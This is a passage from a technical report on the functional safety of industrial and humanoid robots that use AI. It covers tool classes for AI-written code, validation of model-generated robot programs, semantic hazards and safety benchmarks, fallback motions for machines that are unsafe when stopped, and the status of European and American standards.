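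A company that wanted to certify a learned avoidance function in that interval would have to agree with its assessor on a substitute, probably based on TR 5469 and a draft of TS 22440, and might have to repeat some of the work when the final specification came out. The owner of the example cell can avoid the wait by keeping the planner at level D, where the existing standards for the scanner, the safety controller and the stop are sufficient.

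## Judging robot programs and instructions written by AI

A language model can write software for a robot cell without being part of any safety function. The work this creates for the integrator depends mostly on when the arm first acts on the model's output. If a person reviews and tests the program and then freezes it, existing rules on software tools and robot applications cover most of that work. If the model issues new instructions while the cell is running, the standards give much less guidance.

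### AI-written code and the tool classes

Part 3 of IEC 61508 has rules for off-line support tools, the programs that developers use to build safety-related software and that cannot influence it while it runs. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation by a specialist at the testing company UL Solutions, explains the three classes of tool. The last column of the table applies these classes to AI.

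| Class | Definition | Conventional example | AI used for the example cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute to the executable code | Text editor | A model that finds passages in the scanner's manual |
| T2 | It helps with testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one | Static analysis tool | A model that reviews the safety controller's logic |
| T3 | Its output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or its data | Optimising compiler | A model that writes the logic or proposes the size of the scanner's field |

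A model's tool class depends on where its output goes. A model that writes the bin-picking program is not a T3 tool, because that program is outside the safety-related system. If a developer has the same model write twenty lines for the safety controller, it is a T3 tool for those lines, and its usage level under TR 5469 is B1 or B2.

The definition of T3 has no exception for output that somebody reviews, so it still covers a model that only makes suggestions, even if a person reads every line before accepting it. The review matters in the next step, when the evidence is considered.

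For each T3 tool, developers need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler can meet this requirement because the definition of the programming language determines what a correct translation is. A language model has no comparable specification, because nothing defines the one correct program for "stop the arm when someone comes in". Part 3 also requires effective measures against failures that tool faults cause in the finished system. The practical measure for AI-written code is to treat it like code from an unknown programmer and put it through every review and test required for the SIL.

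Part 3 also requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool and to record information about T2 and T3 tools alongside the items they produce. An online model can change without the developer noticing, and the same request can produce different code on different days. Developers should therefore store the code itself as the controlled item, with the model's name and version, rather than rely on regenerating it from the request.

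Safety controllers usually come with a certified programming environment. According to Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing*, users of the company's certified environment need no additional justification to use it for coding and testing, but they must justify using any other tool. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an AI assistant that a developer uses alongside the environment.

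Tests are much less useful when the model that wrote the code also writes them, because it can make the same mistake in both. In the example cell, the arm must keep 1.05 metres from a person. Suppose the model measures this distance from the robot's base instead of from the nearest part of the arm. With the gripper extended 1.5 metres, a person 2 metres from the base may be only half a metre from the gripper, and the program lets the arm continue. If the model makes the same mistake in the test, it puts the dummy 1 metre from the base, the arm stops, and the test passes. A person who works from the safety requirements should write the tests, or at least choose where to put the dummy.

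### Tool rules in the third edition

EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition because it doesn't require a risk analysis of tools. A T1 tool needs no qualification even if its errors can affect safety indirectly. A model that summarises a long specification is arguably T1, but if the summary omits the requirement about late camera images, the code to handle them might never get written.

The third edition takes a risk-based approach, which EL-Sayed outlined in 2024. Developers first rate the tool's impact. Impact class 3 is for tools that generate or transform something and can introduce errors into a safety function, so it would include a model that writes code. They then rate the function's importance from 1 to 4, which appears to follow the SIL, and how well they can detect the tool's errors. The result is the level of confidence they need in the tool. For impact class 3:

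| Importance of the function | Errors show in the tool's own input or output | Errors show only in data derived from it | Neither check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Reading the AI's code line by line would probably belong in the first of the three detection columns, since the reviewer examines the output itself. Tests of the compiled program would belong in the second. If a developer does neither for a SIL 2 stop, the scheme requires confidence level 2 in the model and highly recommends a documented history of successful use. A model that its provider replaces every few months is unlikely to have one. If the developer reviews the code thoroughly, the scheme requires no particular confidence in the model, so careful review is the easier route.

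That result depends on the quality of the review. Twenty lines of function-block logic are easy to check against a requirement, but a reviewer who receives 4,000 lines of C++ and a fluent explanation of them may check the explanation instead of the code. Developers can keep the review manageable by asking the model for small pieces of code that each meet one requirement.

### Validating a program before production

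The bin-picking program has no tool class, but as part of the robot application it still needs checking, whoever or whatever wrote it.

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for industrial robots — Part 2* (2011) defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that the machine meets its requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A program that keeps the arm inside the fence and below its speed limit can pass verification, but it fails validation if it sets oily parts down on a belt where they slide off towards the worker.

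Clause 6 of the 2025 edition of Part 2 covers verification and validation. Its headings name guards, protective devices, the parameter settings of safety functions, and limits on contact with the body, but not the task program, so integrators have to check the program as part of the whole application. Instructions on commissioning and programming belong in the handbook that the integrator supplies. The annex on verification methods was binding in 2011, but its successor, which also covers validation, is informative. Integrators therefore have more freedom to choose methods and more need to explain their choice.

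The Technical Manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, calls for a documented risk assessment of each robot application before commissioning, even if identical equipment stands beside it, because the two robots may follow different paths or handle different parts. A formal validation should include the drawings, the settings of the safety functions and tests of the sensors, since neither a visual inspection nor trust in the integrator is enough.

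The integrator could first check the AI-written program in the example cell for commands that do more than move the robot. Many robot languages let a program set the weight of the load or the position of the tool centre point, and ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on both settings. A program should not be able to change them unless the safety calculation already assumes the worst case.

The next step is a slow trial run, with the robot in manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second. This run can expose wrong targets and collisions, but not faults that depend on acceleration. If the production speed is 2 metres per second, the slow run is eight times slower, and accelerations along the same path are 64 times smaller. If a 2-kilogram part accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared in production, the gripper has to resist 20 newtons. In the slow run it has to resist about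 0.3 newtons, so even a very weak grip passes. The integrator also needs to run the program at full speed with nobody in the cell.

Every branch of the program also needs to be run. A branch for bent parts runs only when there is a bent part in the bin, and six independent yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations. A human programmer can usually explain why a branch exists. A model can also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation isn't evidence of what the code does, so the integrator should delete branches that serve no stated purpose.

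After the program passes, the integrator makes it an ordinary taught program by storing it with a checksum and removing the model's permission to write to the controller.

### Controlling later changes

AI makes new robot programs cheaper, so owners are likely to want them more often, but the risk assessment does not become cheaper at the same rate. *Continuous Integration and Deployment in Manufacturing Process* (Hader, 2026) lists the legal requirement to repeat the risk assessment among the hurdles to reprogramming robots, along with the fact that reprogramming doesn't pay for small batches. A model that writes the program in a minute reduces the cost of reprogramming but leaves the assessment unchanged.

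According to a paper in *Joint Austrian Computer Vision and Robotics Workshop 2020* (2020), every safety-relevant change requires a new assessment unless the original assessment already considered it. An integrator can therefore assess variants in advance, such as five part types and two conveyor heights. The paper warns that a new assessment of an existing system can make a modification impossible, because the layout may not have room for the safeguards the assessment requires.

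| Change in the AI-written program | What the integrator has to do |
|---|---|
| Picks from the right half of the bin first | Test the program; the risks are the same |
| Doubles the arm's speed | Check that the scanner's field allows for the new stopping distance |
| Grips parts by a thinner edge | Repeat the full-speed test for dropped parts |
| Stacks finished parts beside the opening | Assess a new hazard, parts falling on the worker |
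| Uses a blade to trim the parts | Assess the application again, including the tool |

Owners often lack the document they would need for this comparison. *Novel Approach Using Risk Analysis Component to Continuously Update Collaborative Robotics Applications* (2022), by researchers from Siemens and several institutes, notes that European suppliers are not legally required to give customers a copy of the original risk assessment. When a copy does exist, it often can't be edited. The researchers built software that connects to a factory's production system and marks the parts of the assessment that a change may affect. A safety expert still decides whether the risks have changed. In a user test, people overlooked fewer items with the software than with existing methods and found it easier to use.

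In 2022, the researchers observed that software could generate a program for a new part automatically, while people still did the whole risk analysis by hand. The same software could help with AI-written programs, provided each program declares its speeds, tools and targets in a form the software can compare.

### Instructions written while the machine runs

If the owner connects the model to the running cell, it receives each new depth image and messages from the supervisor, and sends the robot a short list of calls to ready-made routines, such as "move to", "grip" and "place". Part 3's tool classes do not apply, because the model is no longer off-line. The integrator has to decide whether each list is input data, a program or a modification.

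One reading treats the AI's instruction as input data. The ready-made routines stay the same, and the instruction only selects among them, much as an operator selects a recipe on a screen. The integrator would then validate the routines once, for every permitted input. An annex in the draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 supports this kind of distinction. It separates systems with fixed, limited or open functionality, and separates configuration from programming. Choosing between "left half first" and "right half first" is configuration of a fixed function, while writing free-form code is programming with open functionality. The annex is guidance for safety-related software, so it applies to the cell's production software only by analogy.

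Treating instructions as data works when there are few choices. Two halves of the bin, two ways of handling bent parts and three speeds give 12 combinations, which an engineer can test in a morning. But eight routines and 20 possible targets give 160 different calls, and more than 100 billion sequences of five calls. Running them all at one test per second would take about 3,300 years. Testing each call separately is possible but doesn't cover the sequences, because a call such as "open the gripper" is safe over the conveyor but unsafe in mid-swing.

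ISO's vocabulary more directly supports classifying the language model's output as a program. The draft revision that ISO circulated in December 2025 defines a task program as a set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions that define the robot's specific intended task. The model's list of calls fits this definition. A new path from the search algorithm does not, because the algorithm only plans movement between positions already in a program, and the draft assigns that movement to the control program, which normally only the manufacturer can modify.

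If each list is a new program, someone has to put each one through the same checks as the frozen program. The draft describes a task programmer as a person designated to prepare the program. An older note in the vocabulary, reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industrial communication body, allows a trained person to modify the program under defined conditions. Neither covers a program that no person wrote. The owner could have the supervisor approve every list before the arm moves, but at one pick every ten seconds the supervisor would have 360 lists to approve each hour and would soon approve them without reading them.

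The published vocabulary, ISO (2021), counts the task program as part of the robot system, so a new program changes the system. If every instruction were a safety-relevant change, the owner would have to renew the risk assessment at every pick. However, there is an exception for changes that the original assessment considered, so the integrator can assess a range of instructions in advance and treat only those outside it as modifications.

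For the example cell, the range might allow only the bin and the conveyor as targets, only the existing gripper as the tool, and parts up to a maximum weight. Conventional software checks each list against the range and rejects anything outside it. Under the worst-command test, this check is a safety function and needs a PL or SIL, unless the scanner, the fence and the arm's limits already make every possible list harmless.

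The range also has to include the space that the arm may use. ISO defines the operational space as the part of the cell used by all the motions that the task program commands. Nobody can draw this space before the program exists, so the integrator has to assume that the arm may use the whole restricted space, which limiting devices enforce.

After a protective stop, the controller should discard any list that predates the reset, along with the old trajectory.

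| Reading | Consequence for the example cell | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Validate the routines and permitted inputs once | Sequences become too numerous to test |
| Program | A person verifies every list | Production is too fast for a real review |
| Modification | Renew the risk assessment unless the original covers the list | Somebody has to define the covered range and enforce it |

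The most defensible approach combines these readings by treating instructions as data within a range that the integrator has assessed and that something other than the model enforces, and as modifications outside that range. No clause heading in ISO 10218-2 covers instructions that software generates during operation. The standard's rules on remote control might apply if the model runs on a distant server, but they address a different problem. An integrator who takes this approach should record the reasoning, because an assessor may read the definition of a task program literally.

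### Hazards of meaning

Some instructions are dangerous even if the resulting motion breaks no limit. Researchers call protection against them semantic safety, because the danger depends on what the objects are and what people will do with them. A controller that monitors only speeds, forces and distances can't detect this danger.

An open blade is the simplest case. A force limit that makes a rounded gripper harmless does not make it safe when it holds a blade. A rounded gripper that presses on a hand with 10 newtons over 1 square centimetre produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the gripper holds a blade whose edge is 0.05 millimetres wide and touches 10 millimetres of skin, the same force acts on 0.005 square centimetres, and the pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, 200 times as high.

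A hot part can injure a worker after the robot has finished moving. Suppose the arm takes a part from a furnace and sets it down in the tray where the worker picks up cold parts by hand. The arm stays below its speed limit and stops while the worker is still 1.05 metres away. The worker then touches the part and is burned. Standstill is the safe state for the moving arm, but it does not protect the worker from the hot part.

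A risk assessment for a fixed task catches both cases because it starts from the task. Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the integrator specifies the intended use, the tooling, the sequence of work including manual steps, and the properties of the processed materials. The integrator must also document the tasks people perform and consult the user about foreseeable dangerous situations. An analyst who lists both "furnace parts, 200 °C" and "worker empties tray by hand" has found the hazard. The remedy could be a separate tray, a cooling time or a guard.

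An open-ended instruction removes the starting point. With 30 kinds of object, four tools, ten places to put things and three conditions an object can be in, such as hot, wet or broken, there are 3,600 combinations, without counting what the worker is doing. Most are harmless, and the dangerous ones often combine items that are harmless separately, as when the robot tidies a rag onto a heater.

The scope of the 2025 edition does not help with these combinations. ISO limits it to intended use and specified conditions of misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. It is hard to decide what an integrator could foresee when any sentence may become a task. ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics* (2025), also lists inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metals and acids, among the hazards the standard excludes. A single instruction from a model to move a bottle of acid could therefore take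 the cell outside the standard.

The example cell is less exposed than this suggests, because the bin contains only cold metal parts. But the model could have the arm balance a 3-kilogram part on the rim of the bin. The worker could then walk in, and the part could slide off even though the scanner had correctly stopped the arm. From a rim 1 metre high, the part would reach the worker's foot at about 4.4 metres per second, with 29 joules of energy.

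### Tests of whether models recognise such hazards

Most of the relevant tests concern two kinds of model. Language models and vision-language models choose what the robot should do. Vision-language-action models are neural policies that turn camera images and an instruction in words directly into movement.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark measures whether a model's high-level decisions respect a written set of safety rules derived from human consensus, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). This suits a model that writes lists of calls, since a reviewer can judge "put the hot part in the hand tray" without seeing the arm move. A good result shows that the model's decisions follow the rules, but not that the arm carries out those decisions correctly.

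Testing a vision-language-action model is harder because a clumsy robot can look safe. If the arm fails to put the hot part in the tray, it may have recognised the danger or merely dropped the part. *HazardArena* (April 2026) separates these explanations by pairing safe and unsafe scenes that have the same layout and require the same movement, so a robot that can do one can physically do the other. In the example cell, the part would be cold in one scene and hot in the other, with the tray in the same place.

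Researchers commonly improve such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on demonstrations of the task. Using the pairs, *HazardArena* found that fine-tuning on safe demonstrations alone can make the model better at manipulation without teaching it when to refrain, an effect it calls hazard amplification. In an invented example, a model might complete 30 percent of the safe tasks and 30 percent of their unsafe twins before fine-tuning, then 80 and 75 percent afterwards. An owner who fine-tunes a model on recordings from a well-run cell should expect this effect, because the recordings contain no examples of refusing.

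*LIBERO-Safety* (June 2026) tests a wider range of conditions together. It varies the scene's appearance, defines tasks at three levels, and includes still and moving surroundings as well as people close to the robot. It covers both physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and semantic safety. Testing them together matters because a model could learn to avoid every obstacle and still carry a blade past someone's face. An automated process can easily generate many collision-free demonstrations for it, but these don't by themselves teach a model about heat or sharp edges.

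Two other benchmarks in the survey address narrower points. ICBench leaves the scene unchanged and gives the robot a contradictory instruction. A robot that carries on as before is responding to the image and ignoring the words, so a supervisor could not rely on typing "leave that part, it is hot". SAFE-SMART turns safety requirements in ordinary language into formulas and checks recorded movements against them. A rule for the blade could be

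always (blade in gripper → d ≥ 0.5 m)

where d is the distance from the blade to the nearest person. To score a run, the checker finds the smallest value of d − 0.5 while the gripper holds the blade. If the distances are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.45 metres, the score is −0.05 metres and the run fails. The check is exact and repeatable, but it depends on someone having written a rule for blades and on the system knowing that the object is one.

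None of these designs produces a failure rate that an integrator could enter in a PFH calculation. Suppose the model receives one dangerous instruction a week, the cell runs round the clock, and every dangerous instruction it misses injures someone. If the model recognised 99 percent of these instructions, someone would be injured about every two years. To stay below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it could miss no more than about one in 6,000. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take about 18,000 test scenes without a miss, and the scenes would have to resemble those in the cell. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between models and finding types of danger that a model overlooks, but they can't support a claim that the model is a safety function.

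### Dividing safety between the model and the controllers

Developers tend to use conventional software to enforce physical limits, as in Römer and colleagues' shield, and AI to judge whether a task's meaning makes it unsafe. *HazardArena* evaluates two such uses of AI. One is a separate vision-language model that checks for danger while the robot is operating. The other adds automatically generated examples of refusal to the training, so that the policy itself learns to decline unsafe tasks.

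| Layer | What it judges | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or added safety model | Whether the task makes sense and is safe | Its own mistakes |
| Refusal training | Whether to begin the movement | Dangers unlike those in its examples |
| Shield or barrier function | Distance, speed and contact | What the gripper holds, unless another system reports it |
| Certified safety functions | A few measured quantities against fixed limits | Anything they do not measure |

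The layers with the strongest evidence therefore don't check what a program or instruction means. Adding a second model helps less than its score suggests if both models were trained on similar data.

Integrators can often solve part of this problem by using sensors to detect hazards that depend on which part or tool the arm is using. If the arm may handle hot parts, a temperature sensor at the tray can send readings to the safety controller, which keeps a gate between the worker and the tray locked until the part has cooled. If the arm can change tools, a coded switch in the tool holder can signal to the safety controller that the blade is fitted, and the controller can then let the arm run only with the fence closed. The model can still choose the task, but an instruction that would expose the worker to one of these hazards leads to a locked gate or a stopped arm.

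This only works for hazards that somebody has thought of, so the cheapest measure is often to limit what the robot can reach. An arm that can't reach blades, furnaces or chemicals can't combine them dangerously. In the example cell, the integrator could also add a sloping rim to the bin, so that a part can't balance there whatever program the model writes.

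## Machines that are not safe when they stop

Almost every robot safety function ends with the robot at a standstill, usually with the motor power off. This works for the arm in the example cell because it is bolted to the floor and spring-loaded brakes hold its joints. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, treats removing the energy as a fundamental safety principle, but says designers must not apply it where a loss of energy would itself create a hazard.

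### Four hazards of stopping

ZVEI's example is a tool that comes loose when the clamping force disappears. If the gripper in the cell held the metal parts with an electromagnet, it would drop them at every power cut. On a robot with a vertical axis, the load can fall even if the gripper keeps hold of it. If the motor loses its torque at once and the brake takes 0.1 seconds to close, the load falls about 5 centimetres before the brake closes. The controller can prevent this by keeping the motor powered until the brake has closed.

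A stop can also leave a person trapped. Suppose the arm pins the worker's hand against the bin wall and travels another 5 millimetres before it halts. If the hand and gripper together give way by 1 millimetre for every 30 newtons, the arm presses with 150 newtons, and the brakes maintain that force until somebody releases them. IBF Solutions notes that ISO 10218-2 distinguishes this clamped contact from a passing knock, where the person can move away.

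A vehicle that stops on a slope may roll away. Suppose a driverless truck brings pallets of parts to the cell down a 5 percent ramp. If it stopped on the ramp with the power off and no brakes, it would be moving at almost 2 metres per second after four seconds. Brakes that close when the power fails prevent this if they are strong enough. The table gives the stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second for brakes that slow the empty truck by 1 metre per second squared on level ground.

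| Load | Level floor | Down the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| Load that doubles the truck's weight | 2.3 m | Over 100 m |

A person standing at the bottom of the ramp would be in danger from a loaded truck whose brakes had closed exactly as designed.

The hardest case is a robot that has to balance. Current humanoid robots are on average 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by an IEEE study group (Prather and Keller, 2025). They stay upright only by constantly correcting their posture. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 0.8 metres in a fall, it releases about 520 joules, 26 times the energy of a 10-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second. Braking the joints doesn't help, because designers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable (Prather and Keller, 2025).

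### What happens to the classification

Under the worst-command test, an integrator can leave the planner out of the safety function because a motor without power can't follow a bad command. That argument fails if cutting the power would hurt someone, because the machine then has to make a controlled movement, such as kneeling or setting down a load. The software that plans and executes this movement is part of the safety function and must meet the PL or SIL required of that function. So must the sensors, computer, drives and power supply that the movement requires.

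With the magnetic gripper, for example, the safety function would have to lower the part to the conveyor before the magnet lost power. If the planner computed that path when the stop began, it would have to meet the software requirements for a planner that performs a safety function. Engineers could reduce the work by verifying and storing a few set-down movements in advance, so that a safety controller would only have to choose one. A gripper that closes by spring force would be better still, because it would hold the part without power and standstill would be safe again. Preferring the spring gripper follows the order of priority in ISO 12100.

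Freeing a trapped hand is a similar problem. A planner that looked for a new way out might press harder on the hand, whereas a safety controller could use recorded joint angles to reverse the last few centimetres of the path.

A balancing robot can fall when it stops, and Prather and Keller conclude that its balancing actions are within the scope of functional safety. If people work where it could fall on them, balance is a safety function in continuous mode. A second function has to bring the robot to a stable posture when a person comes too close. If a neural network does the balancing, it is at usage level A1, and it is probably in Class III for the same reasons as a neural policy that moves an arm.

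*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* examines how much of a stop function certified equipment can cover. A Siemens team put a small humanoid in a conveyor cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and monitored the open side with a light curtain. A safety controller sent the stop signal to the robot by radio. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the stop button and the controller that evaluates its signal have a combined PFH of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, low enough for PL e. Two contactors then cut the power. The humanoid instead has to stand still and balance, using software on a computer that is not safety-rated, so this last step has no PFH and the whole function has no PL.

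The stop category of the standing halt is also uncertain. The Siemens researchers tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off. As long as the robot needs power to stand, the halt is closer to category 2, which is not allowed for an emergency stop. A robot that knelt or sat down before switching off would fit category 1 better.

Prather and Keller doubt that SIL and PL are enough for balance, because whether a recovery succeeds depends on the robot's state and surroundings as well as faults. They recommend also analysing cases where everything works as designed but the result is still unsafe, as the car industry does under ISO 21448. This is a sound objection to relying on a PFH calculated from hardware alone, but a rate per hour is still meaningful. For example, if the robot has to stop for the worker six times a day and every failed stop injures someone,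 PL d allows no more than one failure in 250,000 stops.

### How the standards respond

The three standards that come closest to these machines are at different stages.

| Standard | Machines covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second edition published in June 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition in force, revision at the final draft stage |
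| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright | Committee draft |

ISO 3691-4 covers the truck on the ramp. According to ANSI, the American standards body, it requires brakes that work when the power supply is interrupted and when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The brakes must also stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection, allowing for speed, load, friction and gradient. The scanner in the example would therefore need enough range to cover the loaded truck's stopping distance on the ramp, or the truck would need stronger brakes. The contents pages of ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) also list stability tests and a binding annex on preparing the areas where the trucks run.

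ISO 3691-4 allows a truck to respond in ways other than stopping. It defines a "virtual bumper" as a contactless sensor whose signal makes the truck act, and according to a note, the truck may change its path or speed. If a manufacturer relies on this change of path to protect people, the software that computes the new path is part of the safety function.

The current ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise instability, but the tests it refers to are for wheelchairs, which do not balance themselves. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft of the revision, has separate clauses on power failure, on instability during travel, under load and after a collision, and on moving a robot in an emergency. It lists stability control among the requirements for safety-related control systems, and a binding annex sets the performance of safety functions. The draft does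 not apply to industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 or to driverless trucks. According to the Serbian standards institute, the final draft was registered on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026.

ISO 25785-1 is the first of these standards written for robots that fall over without power. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, in workplaces that restrict or exclude the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction only a person controls, so it would not cover a fully remote-controlled humanoid. A later Part 2 will deal with applications, much as ISO 10218-2 does for robot arms.

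ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, which reports a talk by Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. DIN records a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The draft was out for comment within the committee in June 2026, but the public entry gives only its scope and none of its requirements, so nobody can yet design a robot to meet it.

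Until then, an American integrator can turn to one other document, ANSI/A3 R15.08-1, on industrial mobile robots. Prather and Keller name it as the only safety standard that does not exclude self-balancing machines, and ANSI lists it as reaffirmed in 2026. Its stability rules consider only payloads that are too heavy or too far from the base. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports the publication of a new test standard for walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but that standard measures how well the robots move and sets no safety requirements.

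### Choosing a way to reach safety

| Measure | Motion software that people's safety still depends on |
|---|---|
| Verified fallback motion | The fallback, and any check that it can still succeed |
| Back-up power and controller | The back-up controller, but not the main planner if the two are independent |
| Distance or a tether | None, if it covers every possible fall |
| Time-limited operation after a fault | Whatever the function needed before the fault |

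A humanoid robot in mid-stride may be unable to stop safely, however good its fallback motion is. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a state as stoppable if the fallback has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot from that state to a stable standing posture without a fall or forbidden collision. They simulated the fallback from states that occur in normal operation, trained a neural network on the results to predict this probability, and then ran more simulations where the network's errors were largest. The robot triggers the fallback as soon as the predicted probability drops below the chosen value, so that it stops before entering a state where stopping would fail.

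This resembles the shield for robot arms, which always keeps a verified stop ready. However, the humanoid relies on a learned estimate rather than a proof like the shield's, and the estimate applies only to one fallback and to the tasks in the data. The final posture also needs power, so a robot with a failing battery must then kneel or sit.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a second fallback for states where an upright stop would be worse than a controlled fall. If the software estimates that the robot can no longer stop upright, the robot damps its joints and goes down. In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states that differed from the training data. The software's predictions that a state was stoppable were correct 99.78 percent of the time, or wrong about once in 450. At six stops a day, that would mean one wrong prediction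 every two and a half months, though these starting states were probably harder than those in ordinary work. Showing a rate of at most one failure in 250,000 stops with 95 percent confidence would take about 750,000 stops without a failure, so even with a perfect score, this test would have been too small to demonstrate PL d.

A legged robot needs back-up power and control to kneel safely if its main systems fail. If kneeling takes 5 seconds at 500 watts, it uses 2,500 joules, or 0.7 watt-hours, far less than a phone battery holds. Taking over in time is harder than storing enough energy. With a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so the back-up controller has to detect a crash of the main computer and take over within a fraction of that time. It can be much simpler than the main planner because it only has to get the robot down.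 But neither controller can make the robot kneel safely if a knee motor has failed, since both use the same legs.

Keeping people beyond the reach of a fall removes the planner from the safety function, but it needs a lot of space. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. If a standing robot 1.63 metres tall topples without bending from a lean of 5 degrees, it takes about 1.2 seconds to fall. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres in that time, so the separation distance is 1.63 + 1.92 = 3.55 metres, more than three times the 1.05 metres for the example arm. In a cell like the Siemens one, a robot of that height could fall across the nearest edge from anywhere inside.

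Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports a further objection, that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while humanoids are valuable because they touch things. This objection matters less in a factory where the robot only has to touch parts. Prather and Keller also suggest that when a person approaches, the robot stand still in a posture from which it would fall away from the person. The choice of posture would then be part of the safety function. They also mention air bags and overhead gantries. A gantry that can catch the robot anywhere in its work area makes cutting the power safe again, but it limits where the robot can go.

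ZVEI describes time-limited operation, in which a machine with two safety channels can keep running after one fails because the other still performs the safety function. A "decision-maker", with a safety level at least as high as the function's, determines whether the fault is tolerable. If it is, the machine warns the operators and runs for a limited period, which ZVEI puts at up to a week for existing systems. The machine must stop when the time runs out or a second fault occurs, and it may not start another period without a repair. It can run longer if the manufacturer has provided for other measures, such as extra barriers or a safety function that limits the machine to creep speed.

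The method covers only random hardware faults. ZVEI counts every systematic failure as intolerable, so a planner that steers a robot badly because of a software error does not qualify for a grace period.

A balancing robot that has lost one channel should also keep running for far less than a week, because a second fault could leave it unable to lower itself safely. Suppose the remaining channel develops two dangerous faults per million hours. Over a week, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 3,000. If the robot takes ten minutes to put down its load, walk to an empty corner and kneel, the chance is about 1 in 3 million. The robot can then wait there for repair with its power off.

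## Getting the machine assessed under European and American rules

Standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary in themselves and gain force through laws and contracts, which work differently in Europe and the United States. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets legal safety requirements before it goes into service. In the United States, no federal agency approves robot cells before sale, and most of the legal duty falls on the employer who uses them.

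### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in Europe

European machinery law sets broad requirements, such as that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and standards supply the technical detail. At the request of the European Commission, the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec write or adopt a standard, and the Commission then publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From that day the standard is "harmonised", and authorities must presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use other methods but then has to explain how they satisfy each requirement. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of the robot standard, describes itself as one voluntary means of conforming.

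The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 this status on 7 September 2026. It lists them under the Machinery Directive, in force since 2009, together with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 and an amendment to IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1:2023 had joined the list in 2024, according to the *TC 128 Annual Report 2025* (2025) from NSAI, the Irish standards body. The decision keeps the 2011 editions of ISO 10218 on the list, so for now a manufacturer can use either edition.

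The listing came 19 months after ISO published the standards. IBF Solutions attributes a temporary halt in the listing of international standards to the Malamud case, a legal dispute over free public access to them. In the meantime, CEN and Cenelec stated on their website that no listing of the robot standards was expected, which could have led readers to conclude that the standards had failed the Commission's assessment.

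The new listing lasts only 135 days, because the same decision repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, when the Directive expires.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. In their *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027 and the outside assessment of machine learning by at least 24 months. According to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, the Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026, but a later note from the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

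Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before that date can stay on the market. The Directive applies if the integrator hands over the example cell in December 2026, but an identical cell handed over in February 2027 has to meet the Regulation.

The Regulation needs its own list of harmonised standards. In April, experts had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements, and the European Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard falls short, particularly on AI. ISO 10218 could therefore be listed again with a note that it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI requirements. The integrator should check the list on the day of signing the declaration. If the standard is missing, the integrator can still apply it and cite it in the technical file, but has to argue that following it satisfies the law.

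Standards for the new requirements are late. The European Commission asked for the first of them by 20 January 2026, with follow-up work due by 2034. In April 2026, CEN and Cenelec were still aiming for an October publication of EN 50742, which covers protecting control systems against corruption. If standards don't arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity.

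### Task, movement space and records

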